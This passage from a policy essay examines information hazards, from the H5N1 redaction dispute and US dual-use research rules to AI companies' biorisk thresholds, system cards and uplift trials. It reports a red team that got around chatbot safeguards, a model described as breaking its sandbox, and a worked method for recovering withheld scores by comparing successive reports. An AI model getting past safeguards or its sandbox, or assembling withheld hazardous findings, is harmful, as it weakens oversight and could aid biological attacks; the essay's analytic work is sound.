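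HHS passed the recommendation on to the journals as non-binding advice, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. The editors agreed to consider it if the government found a way to give the full results to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). The plan therefore depended on managed access as well as redaction.

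### What the omissions could protect

In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to publish an idea and withhold the data. The idea was already public. Fouchier had presented his work at an influenza conference in Malta in September 2011, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, and journalists had covered it heavily. Redaction could protect only the details, and only if readers could not work them out from the redacted papers, accounts of the conference talk, and earlier scientific literature on the virus.

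What redaction achieves against a given reader is

protection = P(replicates | full paper) − P(replicates | redacted paper and public baseline).

Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert team would succeed with a probability of 0.90 using the full paper and 0.85 without the details. Redaction then lowers the team's chance of success by 0.05. It makes almost no difference for an amateur, who would fail with either version. For a competent team outside the field, it might lower the chance from 0.5 to 0.1, a reduction of 0.4. As with the milk paper, redaction matters most for readers between the experts and the amateurs, and reading the manuscripts cannot show whether many of them want to cause a pandemic.

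Ehrlich recalls that the board discussed who could reproduce the research and what facilities they would need, so its members did consider different readers. But neither of its 2012 reports compares the redacted text with what was already public, so it is hard to say how much protection the omissions would have provided.

The gaps in the redacted papers would also have revealed what kind of detail the experts thought dangerous, which the conference talk did not reveal. The Department of Energy had faced the same problem with Morland's article. Editors can make such gaps less informative by cutting more than they need to, but each extra cut makes the paper less useful to other scientists.

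Having two papers on one subject made redaction harder still. If *Nature* had printed something that *Science* had cut, a reader could have used one paper to fill a gap in the other. Somebody had to compare the manuscripts line by line, and the board was better placed to do this than editors working separately, because it had both manuscripts and each editor would have had only one.

Finally, omissions lose their value once someone else publishes the missing details. Fouchier and Kawaoka had reached similar conclusions at about the same time, which suggests that other groups might follow. If the chance of another group publishing the details were 20% a year (another invented figure), there would be about a 33% chance that they were still unpublished after five years. That delay may be well worth having if governments use the time to prepare, but anyone who decides to redact should explain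 what the delay is for.

### No way to share the removed details

The US government promised to find a way to give the details to people with "a legitimate need", in a statement that the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 transmissable research key documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012) reprinted. It had not found one when the board met again in March, or by the board's November report. Officials could publish research openly or restrict it severely, for instance by classifying it, but had no option in between.

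One obstacle was that nobody had the authority to choose the recipients. Fouchier's laboratory was in the Netherlands, and the journals had readers worldwide. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* concludes that there was no authority "able and willing to decide on distribution".

The board wrote that many of the difficulties were legal but did not list them. Freedom-of-information law is an obvious one, because anyone could have requested the removed details if a federal agency had held them to pass to approved scientists. The agency could have used the exemption for classified records only if it had classified the details, and the 2009 order restricts classifying basic research. Even if the agency had managed to classify them, most of the foreign virologists who needed the details would have had no clearance to read them.

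Export-control law created another problem. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis*, a later paper about a different virus, explains that American research becomes subject to export control if its authors do not publish it openly. They then need a licence to share or even discuss it with people outside the United States. By this account, the controls would have kept unpublished bird flu details from America's partners in the World Health Organization (WHO), even though scientists could have published the same details to the whole world without a licence.

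The Dutch government took nearly the opposite position. Ehrlich records that it invoked European export-control law before the March meeting. It held that sending the manuscript to a journal abroad was an export, so Fouchier needed a licence. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012, but he challenged the requirement because it would let a government veto a scientific paper. A Dutch court ruled against him in 2013. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed the licence, which left the question unresolved, like the born-secret doctrine after the *Progressive* case. Together, the two countries' rules could control the details whether *Science* left them out or Fouchier tried to include them.

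Even a lawful arrangement for restricted sharing would have risked leaks, because flu surveillance involves many laboratories in many countries. As a hypothetical example, if each recipient independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 recipients and about 39% with 500. But the details were useful only if they reached the people watching for the virus. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the National Academies workshop in 2025 that sharing research only with legitimate users is ideal but extremely difficult in practice. Researchers tried versions of managed access for other biological work that year.

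### The reversal in March 2012

On 30 December 2011 the WHO warned that the new research could undermine an agreement on pandemic preparedness that its members had reached earlier that year. After the WHO held a meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (2012). Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts, and HHS asked the board to review them again.

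At its meeting on 29 and 30 March, the board questioned the authors, heard unpublished findings about the virus in the wild, and received a classified security briefing. It then voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes both sides' reasoning. The majority believed that the revised manuscripts did not give anyone the means to do harm in the near term. In their view, the data might also improve surveillance of the virus and help governments decide which vaccines to stockpile. They thought that if the data were withheld, other countries might see the United States as keeping useful health information to itself and cooperate less in preparing for a pandemic.

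The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's revised paper would still directly enable misuse in the near term. They doubted that the benefits would arrive soon, because laboratory results might not match what happened in nature and health agencies were not equipped to use the findings quickly. Both sides had read the same manuscript and heard the same briefings. The board concluded in its November report that such assessments "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments", which makes it difficult for an outsider to say that either side was mistaken.

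The board had also changed its test. In December it had found that the harm of full publication exceeded the benefits. In March it supported unrestricted communication unless the information could be directly misused to pose a significant near-term risk, or the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. The March test favours publication more strongly, so the change of test may explain part of the reversal.

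Kenneth Berns, a geneticist on the board, gave a more practical explanation. In *One Study, Two Paths*, he said that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international mechanism for forwarding the details and no agency would take on the job. The board's official findings call the need for such a mechanism critical, but do not give its absence as a reason for publishing. Michael Osterholm, a flu expert on the board, called the information presented at the meeting "one-sided" in a letter described in CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*. He wrote that members had heard how important the findings were for surveillance, but nobody had briefed them on how well existing surveillance worked.

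Both accounts could be true, since members may have changed their minds for different reasons, but they support different lessons. If the papers were less dangerous than the board first thought, redaction was unnecessary in this case but might work in another. If Berns was right, the board could find a future paper extremely dangerous and the only options would still be to publish it in full or suppress it. The board was evidently worried about this, because it predicted that such findings would emerge "in the very near future" and urged the government to build a mechanism for sharing them.

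One condition in the board's March advice resembles a judgement about combinations of information. The board named a further kind of information that would have made the Fouchier manuscript much more dangerous, and said the paper should not include it. This is the situation Lewis and colleagues described, in which the hazard of each piece of information depends on what else is known. But the advice covered only the contents of one manuscript. It gave nobody the task of checking whether the omitted information was already in print or watching for it in other laboratories' papers.

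NIH's director, Francis Collins, and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the recommendation in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### US policies on dual-use research since 2012

Ehrlich thought officials should have spotted the problem when the scientists first proposed the experiments, and most later policies have tried to catch such problems at that stage. The government issued the first of these policies at the end of the board's first day of meetings in March 2012. It covered dual-use research of concern, which the board had defined in 2007 as research whose products or knowledge "could be directly misapplied by others" to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment.

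The word "directly" matters for the mosaic effect because a finding that becomes dangerous only when someone combines it with another paper is not obviously one that others could directly misapply. A reviewer could therefore clear it without breaking any rule. The 2024 version of the definition, quoted in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), has a similar effect because it covers knowledge that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification".

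The table describes the main policies. Its entries up to 2024 follow Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). Its entry on the 2026 policy follows a legal summary, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

| Policy | Research covered | What reviewers must consider beyond the project |
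|---|---|---|
| March 2012, funding agencies | Work with any of 15 listed agents and toxins that might produce any of seven listed effects | Nothing specified |
| February 2013, HHS | Proposals likely to make H5N1 spread between mammals | Other HHS research on H5N1 |
| September 2014, research institutions | The same as in March 2012 | Nothing specified |
| 2017, HHS and other departments | Work creating, using or transferring pathogens enhanced to pandemic potential | Nothing specified |
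| May 2024, whole government | Broader versions of the categories from 2012 to 2017 | Anything that intelligence and law-enforcement agencies choose to share |
| July 2026, whole government | Work with any biological agent that might have listed dangerous outcomes | Nothing that Mondaq reports |

None of these policies, as Epstein and Mondaq describe them, tells reviewers to ask what a project's findings would reveal when combined with other published work. The 2013 framework came closest, because it had HHS judge each proposal in the context of all its other H5N1 research. Epstein does not say what reviewers were supposed to look for, and they may have used the comparison to avoid paying for the same work twice. The comparison also left out research that HHS had not funded, which an attacker could read just as easily. The 2024 arrangement let people with knowledge of adversaries contribute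 to a review, so a combination of findings might have come up, but only if one of their agencies had noticed it.

The board had suggested a fuller test in its November 2012 report, which listed four attributes of H5N1 research that might need something other than ordinary publication. One was that misuse would require "little or no additional information", along with readily accessible expertise, technology or materials. This covers what a reader would still need, but the condition about accessibility applies to the expertise and materials, not to the information. Read literally, it excludes a paper that an attacker would have to combine with ten others, even if all ten are in any university library. The board also told reviewers to consider findings from related viruses, but to judge how dangerous a new strain was, which is a narrower question than what a reader could assemble.

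Reviews of funding proposals neglect combinations partly because reviewers do not yet know the findings and can only guess what they might combine with. A review for the mosaic effect would have to happen again before publication, when editors usually decide alone. Ehrlich proposed a permanent presidential commission that journals, institutions and funding agencies could consult. She wanted it for consistency and independence, but such a body would also have seen papers from several journals at once.

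Very few projects went through the strictest reviews. The government stopped funding some influenza and coronavirus experiments in October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, and HHS resumed funding them in December 2017 under its new framework. Epstein counts only four proposals that HHS evaluated under that framework in the following seven years. But in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research of the kind it covered. Either some respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant work escaped review, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

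The policies became more cautious about publication. Under its 2013 policy, HHS would fund covered H5N1 work only if it expected the researchers to share the results broadly. The 2017 guidance instead required them to communicate the results responsibly. Epstein reads this change as recognising that broad sharing might sometimes help people misuse the results. The new wording lets a funding agency ask for restraint, but it doesn't supply the sharing mechanism that the board had wanted since 2012.

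On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. The order targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make an organism more harmful by giving it new or stronger properties. Speakers at that year's National Academies workshop were already calling the 2024 policy rescinded, but NIH did not release its replacement until 28 July 2026.

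The new policy bans federal funding for such research and requires institutions to check all their proposed and current life sciences work against its criteria. Borderline projects can still receive money after review by an independent body. Agencies had up to 120 days, ending in November 2026, to issue guidance on carrying out the policy, and much of what reviewers will do depends on that guidance.

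Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky virus research, reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. If he is right, a dispute like the one in 2011 should not arise again over new research funded by the US government, although the two papers remain part of the public baseline. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) also explains that the policy exempts research done entirely on computers unless it leads to a dangerous biological agent or involves a foreign entity of concern. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Under the exemption, computational findings that became dangerous only in combination would not need review until somebody used them to make such an agent.

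## What AI companies' successive safety reports reveal together

The US policy of July 2026 governs work that depends on federal money, but AI companies test their models for biological risks at their own expense and regularly publish the results. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI described this as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached the threshold.

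Anthropic had made a similar choice two months earlier. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out that the model gave a worrying degree of help, so it released the model with stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Anthropic now judges chemical and biological risk against two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it treated CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not, as it had with Claude Opus 5 in July.

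Its next major release came in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. Fable is open to the public but blocks most biology research tasks, while organisations can apply for Mythos through a life sciences verification programme.

Between late May and early November 2026, Anthropic released eight models or pairs of models. It publishes a system card with each release and promises a risk report covering all its models every three to six months. Readers can compare these documents with one another and with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's reports.

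### What each threshold fixes

A threshold is a conditional threat claim, because the company commits to adding safeguards if a model can give a certain kind of help. The four specification fields therefore apply to it. The table covers the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

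| Threshold | Actor | Agent category | Stage | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Known chemical or biological weapons | From making or obtaining a weapon to using it | "Catastrophic", with no figure |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Novel chemical or biological weapons | From design to use | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
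| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Known chemical or biological threats | Creating the threat | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, under the framework's general definition of severe harm |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or an AI system working without people | Novel threats, and also regulated ones if no person is involved | Development, or the full cycle of making the threat | As for High |
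| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Left to "reference scenarios" that the definition does not list | "Severe", with no figure |

Some of these entries come from footnotes. In the notes to its policy, Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates, and it also gives the COVID-19 comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, repeats the main definition of CB-2 without those notes, so people who read only the card get a vaguer claim than those who also read the policy.

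A tester also needs to know what the model's help is compared with, which none of the four fields covers. OpenAI compares it with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, while its definition of CB-1 gives no date.

The measured uplift from a model can depend on the date of the baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice completes some task 2% of the time with 2021 tools, 6% of the time with everything public today, and 7% of the time with a new model. The uplift is 5 percentage points against the 2021 baseline and 1 point against the present one. Lewis and colleagues' test for hazardous information uses the present baseline, which shows what one release adds. But if every company measured only that, each could truthfully call its own contribution small while the total kept rising. Anthropic promises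 to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's contribution looks limited compared with that of competitors' models.

### When the definition changes

Anthropic has changed which actor its threshold for the more serious kind of help concerns. *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post about an earlier model, quotes part of the definition then in use, which concerned raising a "second-tier" state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. The blogger objected that a model could help a state a great deal without meeting the threshold.

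In May 2026 Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2 again, calling the change a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from a commercial service that tracks changes in companies' documents, describes the earlier version as covering help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the new definition, a model must be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist.

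The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* suggests that Anthropic's revision of its threshold mattered. The old threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" threat actors. According to the article, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant actors, but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. Whether they would have met the old one depends on how the company would have read "significantly", but the revision at least meant that it no longer had to decide.

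There is a reasonable case for the new wording, because a tester can compare a team that has the model with a team that has a specialist, whereas "significantly help" specifies no such comparison. But the findings that Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5.1 fell below the top threshold rest on different definitions of that threshold. A reader who compares the two conclusions will see that both models stayed below it and may not notice that Anthropic changed the definition. Comparing versions of the policy benefits the public here, and Anthropic makes this easier by publishing its old policies with the changes marked.

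The finding can also vary within one document. In the summary of its September card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities". In the body, it explained that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as doing so. A trial that found no uplift would count against the first claim but not the second, because a company may take precautions against a capability it has not established.

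### What accumulates

Anthropic designed its reports to fit together. A system card covers one model and explains how it changes the assessment in the latest risk report. Some cards give mainly relative findings. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, Anthropic concluded that the model did not go beyond the company's most capable one. A reader has to open a second document to learn how capable that other model is.

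Companies publish many of the differences between successive models themselves, in words they have chosen. Anthropic described the biological capabilities of Mythos 5.1 as a modest gain over its predecessors, which lets policymakers follow the trend without learning what improved. A problem arises when a reader can calculate a difference that the company did not intend to publish.

Here is an invented example. A company gives model A ten tests, labelled T1 to T10, and publishes only the average score, which is 60 out of 100. Its next report compares model A with a newer model but leaves out T7, which the company now considers too sensitive. On the other nine tests, model A averages 58. The company has never published the score on T7, but any reader can work it out:

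score on T7 = (10 × 60) − (9 × 58) = 78.

A reviewer who looked only at the second report would have approved it as the more cautious of the two. If the company rounded the averages to whole numbers, the missing score could lie anywhere from about 68.5 to 87.5, but readers could still tell that model A did better on T7 than on average. The company could instead leave model A out of the second report, but then nobody could compare the two models on the same tests, which outside checkers particularly want to do.

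The same thing can happen between companies and without numbers. Suppose company X writes that its main concern is area P or Q, and company Y writes that its main concern is Q or R. A reader who assumes they share a concern will infer that it is Q, although neither company has singled it out. That inference may be wrong, because companies that use different thresholds and baselines can easily have different concerns. Judge Tatel made a similar point about the list of detainees, which he thought might lead terrorists to the wrong city.

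Gaps in real cards are also hard to interpret. Anthropic says it may skip laborious studies such as uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, since the results are unlikely to change its assessment. It may also spend less time discussing whether a model has passed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. A missing result may therefore reflect a safety concern, a saving of effort or a question the company considers settled. That ambiguity gives some protection against differencing, but it makes the cards just as hard for honest readers to interpret.

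Corrections can also draw attention to hazardous information. Anthropic prints a changelog at the front of some cards, and the changelog for Opus 4.8 corrects an error about a limit on text length by giving both the old and new wording. This is good practice for ordinary mistakes, but if a company corrected a hazardous sentence about biology this way, it would direct every reader to that sentence. Quietly deleting the sentence would be little better, because anyone who had saved the original could compare the two versions.

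Companies also publish material outside the cards. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). A card describes what someone could do with a model, and a misuse disclosure adds that someone may have tried. This helps governments judge how likely an attempt is, but a reviewer who approved the card months earlier could not have taken it into account.

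Companies cannot simply publish less, because public reporting that began as voluntary is now partly required by law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### What companies withhold, and their reasons

Anthropic says it may redact its risk reports for reasons including legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Of these, only public safety covers "information that could be exploited to cause harm", so a reader cannot assume that a redaction hides something dangerous. The company promises to note each redaction and to try to justify it briefly, but warns that many justifications will be "very high-level".

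A precise justification for a redaction could show an adversary what kind of detail is missing, as the gaps in the bird flu papers would have done. Anthropic can avoid this by being vague. The contents list of its February 2026 risk report includes an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted". This heading reveals almost nothing, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the redaction was justified.

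The promise also covers only redactions, meaning text that the company wrote and then removed, so a list of them cannot show whether the company left out sensitive information from the start. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, praised the August 2026 report for revealing alarming things that the company could have kept quiet, and called it reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

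In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he would not go into detail about how to make biological weapons, for reasons he considered obvious. He did describe the kind of person he feared, a disturbed individual who lacks the skill to carry out an attack alone, and how much harm such a person might do.

His explanation justifies withholding instructions, since nobody needs them to debate policy. But critics have mostly asked for evidence that a model makes such a person more capable. The danger of publishing a method does not explain why a company would withhold the number of people in a trial.

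On 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next generation of models, he wrote that the public is entitled to know what the company thinks, what it is doing and what policies it recommends, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. A company could disclose all three and still withhold its technical findings.

### The critics' case

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the public evidence that AI increases biological risk. They found the studies immature, often speculative and limited in transparency, and concluded that the evidence did not support popular concern about the models of the time. They also wrote that dismissing the danger would be irresponsible. Their conclusion about risk is now dated because newer models have long since overtaken the ones they considered, and later trials of uplift are a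 separate matter, but their criticism of the studies' limited transparency has held up better.

The reviewers' best example is the model card for Claude 3, which Anthropic released in 2024. The company reported "minor uplift", but the reviewers could not find how many people took part, what expertise they had, or whether the result was statistically significant. Without those facts, readers can't tell whether "minor uplift" was a real effect or chance. The reviewers also noticed that the same contractor was involved in three of the four studies they compared. Agreement between companies is weaker evidence if they relied on the same people, and readers can find this out only if every company names its partners.

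Several of the reviewers worked for Cohere and one for Mistral AI, both of which develop language models. They recommended shifting attention from general-purpose models as a whole to models built specifically for biology, which would suit their employers. That is a reason to check their argument, but it doesn't affect their observation about the Claude 3 card, which anyone can confirm by reading the card.

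None of the details the reviewers found missing from that card concerned biology. A sample size, a description of the comparison group and a margin of error contain no information about any agent or method. A company can publish all of them and still withhold the tasks, the participants' answers and any breakdown of results by stage. A statistician would need these same facts first, so safety and checking conflict less than either side often implies.

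Someone who knows that a trial was large and well designed still has to trust that its tasks resembled the real thing. The reviewers' first recommendation shows how hard that is. Peppin and colleagues repeated it in the 2025 conference version, asking researchers to analyse how AI interacts with every stage of causing biological harm instead of testing knowledge alone. Such an analysis would improve the estimates, but publishing it in full would also create the most worrying kind of compilation, an expert's account of where help matters most.

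### The companies' reply

Companies answer that vetted outsiders can check what the public cannot see. Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that Anthropic had briefed government officials on its biological findings and was trying out a way to share them with other AI companies. Under its current policy, Anthropic commits to identifying the most concerning routes to a novel weapon and sharing them with policymakers, along with recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats. Before the November release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two private evaluators, Frontier Design and METR, tested the underlying model.

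Anthropic's rules for outside review of its risk reports are more demanding than this. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic may withhold from them only what the law or its legal rights require. They publish their own assessment, including whether they agree with the stated reasons for each redaction and whether the hidden material bears on any disagreement they have with the company. They can report all of this without revealing the material. Judge Tatel wanted something similar when he pointed out that an agency could explain itself to a judge in private, but Anthropic's reviewers also report to the public.

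The weakness is that the review is required only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that an outsider could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic defines "highly capable" by how far a model can automate AI research, so a risk report on a model below that level could leave out nearly everything about biology without triggering a review. In September the company judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached that level. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at any time, but The Next Web reported after the August risk report that it had not done so.

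A company can let an outsider read redacted text and publish an opinion on it, as one has done for automated R&D. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of the February 2026 risk report that included five passages missing from the public one, and on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to indicate where private evidence had influenced its conclusions. Nobody appears to have published a comparable review of the biological sections.

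### Whether anyone reads across companies

None of these arrangements calls for a reviewer to consider what other companies have published. Anthropic's reviewers assess whether redactions are justified and whether they matter to the report's conclusions. The company may also divide a report among reviewers by expertise, so no outsider has to read all of it. Its policy does provide for comparisons with competitors, but these cover capabilities and safeguards, and Anthropic makes them when it relies on the risks its competitors pose to justify going ahead.

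Comparing every pair of reports would take considerable work. If three companies had each published ten reports, there would be 435 pairs, 300 of them between different companies. Each company can compare a draft with everything already published but not with its rivals' drafts. Two companies that publish in the same week therefore can't check their reports against each other first, just as the two offices that released one digit each could not.

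Government institutes are better placed than the companies to compare drafts, because they can test models from several developers before release and receive findings in confidence, without showing one company another's secrets. But testing a model is a different job from reading a draft, and Anthropic's policy does not call for any institute to read drafts. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong, announced an agreement for members to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. That could help companies recognise a dangerous combination, but it does not make any of them responsible for looking for one.

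The people who read the cards in sequence are mostly volunteers. The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* focuses on "areas of change" in a card of more than 200 pages, and ConductAtlas sells alerts about new wording. Such readers are good at catching a company that has quietly weakened a promise. But they see a report only after publication, and a reader who noticed that two cards together revealed something dangerous could not announce it without completing the mosaic. The reader could warn the companies privately, but each could answer that its own card was harmless.

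## Whether AI makes scattered public facts easier to combine

Comparing hundreds of pairs of company reports would take people weeks, and older thinking about compilations relied on such work being slow. Quist, in his exception for expert additions, and Judge Warren, in his concern about the skill behind Morland's article, also assumed that combining facts is hard work. That may no longer be true if anyone can ask a language model to do it.

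Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, made an early version of this argument in June 2023. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), he wrote that language models, unlike search engines, can synthesise knowledge from many sources, explain it to non-experts and point out things the user did not know to ask about. He left open whether the chatbots of the time actually taught people more than a search engine did, and called many of the risks speculative. He also noted that a recent exercise, in which students without scientific training spent an hour planning an attack with chatbots, had no comparison group, so nobody knew what the students could have found online.

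Peppin and colleagues were sceptical. They argued that a model should be judged by what it adds beyond internet access alone, and that the studies up to 2024 that made this comparison had found no significant gain. They also quoted a US commission on biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk because they provided no information beyond what was already online.

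The commission's reason does not rebut Sandbrink's argument, because compiling facts can be useful even when none of them are new. Wein and Liu built their milk model from public inputs, and HHS still objected to it. To settle the question, researchers have to compare what people achieve with and without an AI model.

### The first controlled comparisons

In early 2024, RAND, an American policy research institute, published one of the first comparisons of attack planning with and without a chatbot, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts then scored the plans on a 9-point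 scale for whether the biology and the operation would work.

The teams with chatbots scored 0.22 points lower on average. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. With only 12 teams, the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible. None of the plans was sound enough to base an attack on. One of the two chatbots also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. The result therefore applies to the chatbots of summer 2023 with their safeguards in place.

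RAND later added a team skilled at getting around safeguards, and its plan received the highest score, 5.24. The researchers attributed the biological part of that score mainly to the team's diligent reading of published research, not to the chatbot. They concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. The score is not quite comparable with the others, because only four experts assessed the plan and they did not hold the final round of discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A drop that large would have put the plan below another team's, which scored 5.11.

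OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of 100 people working alone. Half had doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave some of each group only the internet and the rest both the internet and GPT-4. Average accuracy scores on a 10-point scale were 0.88 higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experts' larger gain is hard to interpret because OpenAI gave only them a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions.

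OpenAI also scored the answers for innovation, partly to see whether GPT-4 helped people synthesise information in new ways. It found no trend suggesting that GPT-4 did. This came close to testing Sandbrink's claim, but the result is weak evidence against the claim because, as OpenAI acknowledged, participants may not have needed new approaches if familiar ones were enough.

As a precaution against information hazards, the company based each task on a different agent and process to limit what participants could learn, and it did not publish the full list of tasks. This was sensible, but separating the tasks meant that participants never had to connect their answers, so the study could not show whether GPT-4 would have helped them do so.

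Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both organisations might have overstated their results, since they had tested planning and finding information but not making anything. He also described a dispute about OpenAI's use of a correction that set a stricter threshold for statistical significance. Without it, the gains would have counted as significant. Researchers usually apply such corrections because measuring many outcomes will produce some apparent effects by chance. With ten independent tests at the conventional 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. But a regulator who worries more about missing a real danger than about false alarms could reasonably prefer the looser threshold and read the same data as mild evidence of uplift.

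### Better models and written tests

By 2025 the leading models were much better at biology questions. That year's Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that arise in laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. They scored between 48.3% and 61%, all above the reference score of 31%, which is itself above the median for experts answering questions in their own fields. Only one percentage point separated the top five models, so someone who wants help with such questions does not depend on one company.

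A model that answers well may still be of little use to someone who does not know what to ask. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether models helped 57 novices, who worked on eight sets of written and computer-based tasks for up to 13 hours at a time. Some could choose among several models, mostly from the first half of 2025, and the others had the internet without AI. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had the internet but no models on three of the four task sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

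A ratio of about 4.16 could describe a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%, so it needs careful interpretation. Some participants had experience testing language models and may have used them better than most novices would. Even so, models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were evidently not getting the best results the models could produce.

AI developers run similar trials on their own models. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift among novices in its 2025 trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and that this finding contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues also criticise earlier uplift studies for testing one model at a time, sometimes with only 8 to 10 participants.

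Anthropic has also tested people with doctorates in biology. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, participants with the model scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as those with only the internet. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a 2026 trial with 33 participants, in which written plans scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even the best plans were not fully workable. These gains are larger and clearer than those RAND and OpenAI found in 2024, as expected from better models. However, the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and Anthropic designed the tests of its own products.

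### The laboratory trial

None of these studies required laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial that did, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the companies' usual safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

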